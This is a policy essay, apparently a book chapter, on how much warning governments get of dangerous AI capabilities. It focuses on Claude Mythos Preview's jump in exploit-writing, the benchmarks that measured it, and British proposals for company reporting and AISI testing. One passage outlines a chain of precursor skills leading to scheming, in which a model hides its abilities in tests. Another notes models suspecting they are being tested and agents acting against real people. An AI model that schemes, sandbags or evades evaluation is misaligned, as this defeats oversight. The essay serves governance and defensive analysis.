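A sceptic can object that a precautionary rating places little burden on a company and reveals little to anyone else. Opus 4's main new protection was a set of smaller models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected these to need only moderate extra computing, and it kept the right to remove them. The rating also made the company look responsible and its model look powerful. Soon after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the tests behind such decisions measure what an amateur could really do. If they don't, Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger reflects the limits of its tests more than the abilities of its model.

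The safeguards were a greater burden than the objection suggests. Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy such a large file. The filters also sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions. But the sceptic is largely right that the rating revealed little. An official who read it in May 2025 learned that Anthropic was worried and unsure, but not how close the model was to the danger line.

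Anthropic replies that acting early let it develop, test and refine its protections before it needed them. In terms of warning time, the company was reducing R. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and it fixed the few they found. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to do this work while a dangerous model was already in use. The reply is persuasive because experts had forecast AI's skill in virology so poorly.

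However, the extra time mostly benefited Anthropic. Claude's filters don't affect other developers' models, and a government needs far longer to set up screening of synthetic DNA orders than a company needs to adjust a filter. A precautionary rating would be more useful to officials if the developer published, before testing, the result that would trigger its next threshold. Officials could then watch successive models approach that result and start preparing before the company announced a decision.

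## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability that nobody had trained for

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra safeguards because the company's tests could not rule out a danger. Less than a year later, in April 2026, it decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. This time the tests left little doubt that the model could find flaws in widely used software and write programs to attack them far more reliably than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could repair their software first.

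A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. A month before the announcement, Anthropic's public models were good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing exploits. On 6 March Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that it had fixed 22 vulnerabilities found by Claude Opus 4.6, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth of the number of highly severe vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

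Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the vulnerabilities it had found. The company spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two worked, in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's usual protections. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long. By then, Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally for ten days.

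### From two exploits to 181

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) describes a repeat of the Firefox experiment with the new model. The model wrote 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 attempts.

According to the model's system card, Anthropic had turned the experiment into a standard test. The model made five attempts with each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had caused in Firefox, or 250 attempts in all. If the 181 successes come from this version, as seems likely, the success rate was 72%.

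Almost all of the 181 successful attempts on Firefox relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired, because the model kept recognising them as the easiest to use wherever it started. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did much better than its predecessors. Altogether it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use one, and only unreliably. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how reliable the model was than of how many kinds of flaw it could attack.

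In a much broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, from roughly 7,000 starting points, and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale. A level-one crash is a nuisance, while a level-five crash gives the attacker control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at level three and none above it. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate, fully patched programs.

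Anthropic also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how often this succeeded.

### How general skill becomes hacking skill

Carlini and colleagues attribute the new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, each of which would plausibly help. To write an exploit, a person has to understand a program well enough to predict what it will do in a situation its programmers never planned for. They then have to reason about how to use the little that a flaw allows to achieve what they want. Most attempts fail at first, so they also need to run the program, work out what went wrong and try again, often for hours. The feedback is clear, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and Anthropic had noted in March that Claude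 does best when it can check its own work.

Modest gains at each step can also compound, just as a small gain in accuracy per token can turn a long answer from usually wrong to usually right. If an exploit took 20 steps and one mistake ruined it, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 98% would raise the success rate from about 1% to 67%. A real model can correct some of its mistakes, but its exploits could still go from almost never working to usually working without any new kind of skill.

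Some of Anthropic's evidence fits this explanation. After reading a few records of Claude Sonnet 4.6 working on Firefox, Anthropic staff hypothesized that this older, weaker model could identify the same two promising flaws as Mythos Preview but could not turn them into anything useful.

The model's general ability had also risen unusually fast. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on when the company took the acceleration to have begun. Anthropic attributes the change to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has kept secret. This faster general progress may help explain the unexpected jump in hacking ability.

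Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim that it "did not explicitly train" the model for hacking, because they can't see the training data. The claim also doesn't rule out indirect training. A developer that rewards a model for working code will probably reward it for repairing bugs too, and Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer can't prevent this ability by leaving hacking out of the training, and an official can't rule it out by asking what a model was trained to do, so someone has to test the model.

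### What the British government's testers found

AISI provided the most important evidence from outside the company, reporting its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

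Real attacks involve many such tasks in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, only six more than the next best model, Opus 4.6, which never finished.

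The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because nobody was defending it, it had no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

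AISI later received a newer version of the same model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, it reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. For several weeks, the best independent evidence available to the public had been about a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

### Tests that were too easy

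Many existing tests gave little sign of how large the jump was. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, and it succeeded every time, so the test could no longer measure improvement.

A test can stop being useful while models still score well below 100%. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI points out that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Some of the 17 points Mythos Preview missed therefore depended on how it interpreted the instructions and had little to do with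 its skill.

AISI had the same problem with its shorter exercises. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, completed five of the six every time, and completed the sixth when AISI removed the limit. The limit understates what models can do, but AISI keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

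When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough to measure it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two harder tests appeared within weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and checks for 16 levels of partial progress. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws from several kinds of software and gives the model two hours for each.

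| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed (first version tested) | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw exploited | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The same two models score fairly close together on CyberGym but differ tenfold on ExploitGym. Anthropic ran its own models on both new tests, which calls for some caution, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results and transcripts from their test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the standard setup, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the exploitable ones.

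The evidence is mixed on whether finer measurement would have given earlier notice. Anthropic was already grading crashes on five levels, and gradual improvement should have filled the middle levels before reaching the top. Instead, Opus 4.6 reached level three once, and its successor reached level five ten times, with only a handful of crashes at levels three and four. On ExploitBench, however, Opus 4.6 made some partial progress that earlier models had not. If a similar test had existed in February, Anthropic could have seen exploit-writing begin to improve one model sooner.

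### About seven months early

By June there were enough harder tests for Epoch AI to estimate the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single score called the Cyber-ECI. It compared each model with a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

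Extending the trend would have predicted a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027, but it arrived in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was three months early, with an interval of one to five months. Because the two models' intervals overlap, the index is better evidence that both were ahead of the trend than of how far apart they were.

Forecasters had just revised their trends upwards. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its internal estimate to 4.7 months. An independent study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster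 trend.

The trend was right about the direction, but Mythos Preview arrived earlier than it implied. An official who believed the trend in February would have been preparing for such a model, but would have expected to have until the autumn.

### Was it hype?

Many security experts thought the announcement was exaggerated. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic, and it worked". The most concrete objection came from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices.

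*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes what happened when Stenberg accepted an offer to have someone with access scan curl with Mythos Preview. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours' work, his team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Older AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he considered all modern AI models far better than traditional tools at finding flaws in code.

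The security company AISLE made a similar case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, where Fort reports that small, cheap models with downloadable weights reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. He argues that the advantage lies in the expert system built around a model. According to Aspen Digital, the security engineer Niels Provos also produced findings like those of Mythos by connecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to better tools.

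AISLE's test was much easier than the original task, though, because it gave the models the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the small models recognised the flawed code in all 18 cases but also reported flaws in 12 of 18 cases where there were none. At that rate, if one piece of code in a thousand were flawed, a programmer would have to dismiss 666 false alarms to find it.

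Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI explains that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version AISI tested. The later version finished in six of ten, but this is not decisive, because two equally good models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower and the new exploit tests are better evidence that the final version was ahead.

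Epoch AI's main answer to the sceptics is that finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and that their examples mostly concern finding. It considers the jump in exploit-writing clear but is much less sure about a jump in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in the products of 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a company that spends several times as much on searching will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

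This seems right about exploits, but Epoch AI also suggested that older AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, and that claim needs qualifying. Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. That single scan had therefore missed most of what was left to find. Nobody has published how much computing time it used, so it may have been a poor test of the model.

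If sceptics such as Provos and AISLE are right, models that anyone could buy or download could already find many serious flaws before April, and what changed was that people started looking. That would be a failure of elicitation like the one with GPT-3. It would also mean that officials were even later to notice models' ability to find flaws than the April panic suggested.

### Who knew, and when

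Anthropic saw early in training that the model was likely to be very strong. Its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues described their findings as about a month's work, so the company probably had good evidence of the hacking ability by early or mid-March. News of the model leaked in March, but a leak gave banks little to base their preparations on.

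Anthropic briefed senior American officials and some industry leaders before the model's release, according to an unnamed source in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters report published by RTÉ. The source gave no date for the briefings, which took place even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the two were in court.

AISI probably had the model before the announcement as well. It calls its work pre-deployment testing, and the system card of 7 April describes results from unnamed outside testers that closely resemble AISI's. In both sets of results, the model took over a company network but not an industrial one.

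On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. They had little notice, and many could come only because they were already in town for another meeting. The public learned of the meeting with Bessent and Powell on 10 April, the same day that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out".

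Hassett's remark makes the arrangement sound more official than it was. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a law did. The White House did not issue an executive order on advanced AI until June.

Other countries reacted over the following two weeks. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. On 15 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos a major concern in a speech in New York, and British regulators planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight. Anthropic intended to give British financial institutions access the following week. Finance officials from around the world were in Washington for the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings, where Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026)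 found "far more questions than answers" about the model.

Many governments could judge the model only from Anthropic's announcement. The New York Times reported on 22 April, in an article the Miami Herald carried as *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, that all 11 partners Anthropic named were American and that Britain was the only other country with access. The European Commission had met the company at least three times since the release without agreeing on how to share the model. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, had visited Anthropic's staff in San Francisco but had no access either. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected that a company could restrict such a model by "criteria that are opaque and unappealable".

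Anthropic had reasons to be cautious about granting access. It said that the organisations asking for access varied in how safely they could evaluate such a model, and each additional user adds to the risk of a leak. On 21 April it was already investigating a report that unauthorised people had used a version of Mythos. If the report was correct, those people had access before the European Commission did.

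### How long before others caught up

Holding a model back gives defenders time only until someone else has an equally good one. In April Anthropic expected other organisations to release comparable models within about 18 months. By 22 May the company had shortened its estimate, with Cheng and colleagues expecting such models to be widely available in six to 12 months.

A rival model came close to Mythos Preview in less than a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, equalled AISI's first published result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. OpenAI could still monitor its customers and block them. In June, Anthropic released a successor to the general public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block hacking tasks, and kept the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, for trusted partners.

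Models with downloadable weights matter more for attackers, because no company can monitor or withdraw the copies. In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that these models had made it pointless to restrict Mythos. That was premature, because they still lagged behind the leading closed models. In July, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, was comparable on short tasks to Opus 4.6, which had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, and on long tasks to the older Opus 4.5. This put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months during most of 2025.

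AISI also warned that this gap could not be used to predict how soon a downloadable model would repeat April's jump. Downloadable models would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026 if they repeated the jump after six or seven months, or around the middle of 2027 if they followed the old trend with the same delay.

The evidence from October favours the earlier date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found on 16 October that GLM-5.3 scored the same on the Cyber-ECI as closed models from six to seven months earlier. That means roughly March or April, and unfortunately the jump falls in the middle of that range. A second Epoch AI study, from 29 October, is stronger evidence. It reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each. The task was different from the one Anthropic set in April, because the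 model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Taking these dates as the points when the ability spread, each group's warning time can be estimated roughly.

| Who | First good evidence | Days until the end of April, when GPT-5.5 was out | Days until 29 October, when GLM-5.3 had written Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 February at the earliest | up to 65 | up to 247 |
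| Senior US officials | Before 7 April | more than 23 | more than 205 |
| AISI | Probably before 7 April | probably more than 23 | probably more than 205 |
| Heads of large US banks | 7 April | 23 | 205 |
| Canadian banks, at their meeting | 10 April | 20 | 202 |
| European Commission and German agency | 7 April, from the announcement only | 23, unable to test | 205, without access for at least the first 15 |

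Whether 205 days was enough depends on how long repairs take. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found in their software. Anthropic publishes a flaw's details at most 135 days after reporting it, so developers who received a report on 7 April had until 20 August. That deadline fell well before GLM-5.3 but long after GPT-5.5. Anthropic also has people check the most serious reports before sending them, so many developers would have heard much later.

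Repairs take longer when everyone needs them at once. In *curl up 2026 summary*, written in May 2026, Stenberg says that more than one security report was arriving every day, twice the 2025 rate, and that handling them took most of his working time. Most of those reports came from people using other AI tools. He expected no significant outside help. For a small team like his, a warning about another thousand flaws is of limited use without more people to fix them.

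The reporting gap was shorter than the wait for repairs, but it would have been easier to reduce. If Anthropic had told bank regulators about the model when its staff began using it, the regulators could have had up to 42 more days before the announcement. But they would have needed a clear account of the test results, which Anthropic may not have been able to provide in late February.

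## Britain: from a proposal for training reports to a state testing institute

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself which governments to brief about Claude Mythos Preview, and when. Three years earlier, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* had recommended that leading AI companies send British officials regular reports on their largest models, starting before training began. Britain later built an institute that tests models itself, usually shortly before release. The institute can find things that a company has missed, but the government still does not regularly receive the earlier information that the paper called for.

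### The foresight gap

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the proposal in 2023. Mulani and Whittlestone had held three rounds of interviews, with AI policy researchers, officials from several British departments, and staff at leading laboratories. They concluded that the government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming", a problem they called the foresight gap. Officials who had no notice of a new ability could only react after a launch, which Mulani and Whittlestone thought had made policymaking hasty and panicked after the release of ChatGPT.

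They expected the gap to widen, partly because companies were publishing less. OpenAI, for example, had withheld details of GPT-4's compute and design. Companies were also starting to test their models more carefully before release, so the public heard about them later. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Such testing is sensible, but it can widen the gap unless the company tells officials what it is finding.

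### What a company would report

Mulani and Whittlestone's main proposal was a training-run report. A company would write one for each new model that used an unusually large amount of compute or had unusually general abilities, and would add to it as the model developed.

In the part of the report on evaluations, the company would describe what it intended the model to do and how well it expected the model to perform. It would list every evaluation it had run, including tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking and weapon design, and give the results. It would also explain how large the testing effort was, who took part and what safeguards they used.

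The rest would cover compute: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the company had connected them, and where the data centre was. Companies have these figures early because they must budget for a training run before starting it. Officials could use them to estimate how strong the next models would be and how quickly they had to make policy.

The company would send the government the first version of the report at least a month before training, if possible. That version could contain little more than plans and compute figures. Later versions would add test results from unfinished copies of the model. The company would send a fuller report at least a month before release and update it again once customers were using the model.

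A very small team in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, would read the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested one policy manager and two technical specialists, perhaps on loan from other organisations. The team would turn the reports into advice for standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers. For instance, if several companies reported that their models had become much better at hacking, the team could warn the people responsible for protecting power stations without revealing any company's secrets.

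The week the proposal appeared, the government announced that three leading laboratories had pledged "early access" to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed this but did not think it could replace the reports. A company might have run tests that officials lacked the skill or equipment to repeat. Typing questions into a model also wouldn't show officials how much compute it had used. And a company can't give access to a model until it has trained it, whereas a report could arrive before training started.

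The argument for outside testing is equally good. A company can report only what it has found, so reports shorten the reporting gap but not the discovery gap. Even a perfect report on GPT-3 would have left out step-by-step reasoning, which outside testers with access to the model might have found.

### Leaks, and reasons not to look

Mulani and Whittlestone had two main worries about their scheme. The first was that sensitive details might leak to rival companies or to people who would misuse them. They wanted only a few trusted officials to see complete reports, and the government and the companies to agree on rules for how officials could use each disclosure and who else could see it. They thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak.

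Every additional copy of a secret adds some risk, but the companies may be easier targets than the government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, as saying that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a hostile country could steal the models directly and would have little need to steal a summary from a ministry.

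The other worry was that companies might test less to avoid finding results that could bring them legal trouble. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the government commit to how it would use the information, and perhaps protect companies from liability for what they disclosed. They also feared that making reporting compulsory, or requiring companies to report the same facts to several offices, could lead companies to share less information, and of lower quality. Partly for this reason, they proposed a voluntary scheme with a single recipient.

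The section on the size of the testing effort would also help, because an official who read that a company had found no biological danger could check whether it had spent three months or an afternoon looking. This would make neglect easier to notice, though it would not force anyone to run better tests.

### Reporting the early signs

A company that reports on a fixed schedule still has to decide which findings are too important to wait for the next report. In December 2024, Pistillo and Stix, both at the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed an answer in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They reviewed the laws, international codes and company policies of the time, and found most of them vague about what developers should share and when.

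Even the public documents could be late. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card 86 days later, on 8 August. All the leading developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Pistillo and Stix wanted to make that promise specific.

The proposal depends on precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chains of events that could lead to an accident. In the proposal's example, a burglar cannot rob a vault without knowing how to pick locks, and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. Developers would agree on a chain of skills for each serious danger and sort the skills into zones by how close they are to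 that danger. When tests first showed that a model had one of these skills, the developer would tell an institute like AISI, without waiting for release.

Pistillo and Stix sketched a chain of abilities leading up to scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Near the start, the model can reason about itself. Later, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Near the end, it can hide its abilities in a test.

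The scheme adds a trigger to Mulani and Whittlestone's reporting schedule, so a company that finds a worrying capability the day after filing a report does not wait until the next one to disclose it. It also helps officials interpret the reports by showing them how many steps remain.

However, testing for precursors is more useful for ruling out a danger than for predicting when it will arrive. A model that really lacks a necessary skill cannot have the dangerous ability, but a model with the skill may still be far from having the ability. Similarly, nearly everyone has the hand-eye coordination needed for burglary, but most people lack the other skills. Alarms early in the chain therefore give more notice than those near the end, but they are less reliable and often false.

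AI models' hacking skills in early 2026 illustrate the problem. Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, Anthropic would have reported Claude Opus 4.6's skill at finding security flaws as soon as the company noticed it. Since an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, officials could have inferred that models would probably learn to write exploits next, but not that the next model would write them reliably.

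Pistillo and Stix chose AI safety institutes as recipients because they employ technical experts and do not compete with the companies. In most countries they are also not regulators, so companies have less reason to fear being fined for what they disclose. The institutes would protect information more strictly the closer it came to describing a real danger, and would classify it as secret if necessary. Pistillo and Stix thought AISI was probably handling companies' information at the lowest of Britain's three security levels, with added markings for sensitive and commercial material.

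They also wanted the institutes to alert one another across borders. Thurnherr (2025) is more cautious, arguing in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should not, by default, give the whole international network their test results for unreleased models. A leak could show a rival which lines of research are promising, and companies that felt exposed might stop cooperating. She would allow sharing with individual trusted allies.

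Pistillo and Stix suggest borrowing the "tearline" from intelligence work, a part of a secret report that gives its substance without revealing sources or methods. For example, an institute could warn its partners that a model able to write browser exploits was a few weeks from release, without naming the company or describing the tests, and the partners could start preparing with only that information.

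### What Britain built

Britain had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, which Mulani and Whittlestone mentioned as another body that could run their scheme. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and is now called the AI Security Institute.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports that it has over 100 technical staff, whereas Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for three people. It says the staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it has "substantial funding" and its own computing resources. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

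AISI's access to models began with a vague pledge of early access that companies made in 2023. When Mulani and Whittlestone wrote, the government had not yet worked out how the pledge would operate in practice. "Early" could mean a month before release or a day, and "access" might or might not include a version without safeguards. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Stix recorded that AISI had worked with Anthropic to evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But none of the voluntary international codes they reviewed required a company to share anything before release.

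Companies still take part by choice. Thurnherr warns that an institute without legal powers can lose information if companies stop trusting it, and that the loss is worse if it doesn't know what to ask for. Training reports, even voluntary ones, would help the institute know what to ask for. If an AISI official knew that a company was about to begin its largest training run so far, the official could ask for a copy of the model in good time.

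AISI also publishes trends, which serve part of the purpose Mulani and Whittlestone had in mind. Narayan gave Parliament a figure from its estimates of how fast models' hacking skill is growing. Its comparison of downloadable and closed models indicates roughly how long defenders have before a new ability is available to anyone. It has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*. But these measurements are of existing models, so they did not show in advance that Mythos Preview would arrive ahead of the trend.

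Running tests brings risks that reading reports does not. After its AI agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI had several teams working on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI, the teams tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they design tests.

### The missing early reports

Compared with the 2023 proposal, Britain has built far more at the end of a model's development than at the beginning.

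| Proposed in 2023 | Britain in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three officials to read and interpret reports | AISI, with over 100 technical staff |
| Direct access shortly before release | Yes, when companies agree |
| Companies' own test results before release | Sometimes; Anthropic gave its outside testers its full assessment of Claude Opus 4 |
| Advice for the rest of government | Yes, including published trends |
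| Compute, chips and location of each large run | No public arrangement |
| Notice a month before training | No public arrangement |
| Updates during training | No public arrangement |

Companies may tell AISI some of this in private, and AISI has received unfinished versions of models, including an early version of Mythos Preview. But private conversations depend on personal relationships, and when a company says nothing, officials cannot tell whether anything is happening.

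The dates for Mythos Preview suggest how useful the missing reports might have been. A report one month before the announcement would have been due on 8 March. If "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff, the due date would have been 25 January, a month before Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal does not mention internal use, which mattered much less in 2023. By late January, Anthropic could probably have reported that the model looked very strong, since it saw this early in training. It could not have reported most of the hacking results, which it obtained in March. British officials would have known to prepare for a test, but not what the test would show.

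Pretraining compute would also be less informative now than in 2023, because more of a model's improvement comes from later training. A report today would need to include reinforcement learning and treat the start of internal use as an important date.

The laws under discussion in Britain would not fill this gap. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Officials would hear about damage sooner, but they would get no earlier warning of a model that could cause it. Jones describes a more radical bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without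 the government's support, and most of the relevant training takes place in other countries anyway.

### Washington asks to go first

AISI's dependence on foreign companies became obvious in September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

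By then Anthropic had reportedly already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, dates its launch to 1 September and says only approved American organisations received it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to other countries as quickly as possible.

Butcher writes that the White House's instruction caused Anthropic to restrict the model. Stan, following Politico, says only that Anthropic appears to have agreed to the request. Stan's version is better supported, because Anthropic declined to comment. Agreeing to the request would fit Anthropic's own announcement, though, and a company already in court with the Pentagon had little reason to provoke another dispute. The American official's claim about "every" model is harder to reconcile with AISI's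 testing of OpenAI's Astra in early September, although American agencies may have finished with Astra first.

It is also unclear how much Washington asked of the companies. In Stan's account, they had to wait until American agencies had tested a model before sharing it with AISI, which would delay the British tests. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a request not to share models with AISI at all before release, which would prevent the British tests from giving early warning.

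In practice the difference might be small. Suppose a company allows three weeks for outside testing before a launch, and American agencies take the first two. AISI would have one week left, and METR says it usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. If the American tests overran by a few days, AISI would have only a few days to test.

Some delay is defensible, because a model that can break into widely used software is dangerous to share and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. But British banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so they would start repairing the same flaws later. AISI had also given everyone, including Americans, useful public evidence on Mythos Preview that did not come from the company selling it.

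On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, and The Straits Times carried the news the next day. According to Butcher, Narayan had lobbied privately for the change, which restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is unclear from either account whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 by then, 40 days after its launch. AISI later obtained a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and measured how often the model suspected a test, so access seems to have returned in practice.

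Britain recovered its access through persuasion, and it had no legal right to demand access if persuasion had failed. A British law requiring companies to submit their models would help if a company were merely reluctant, but it would have helped less in September. Mythos 5.1 was not on offer to British customers, so Britain could not have made testing a condition of sale. A company whose own government forbids it to share a model would also have to break one country's rules or the other's.

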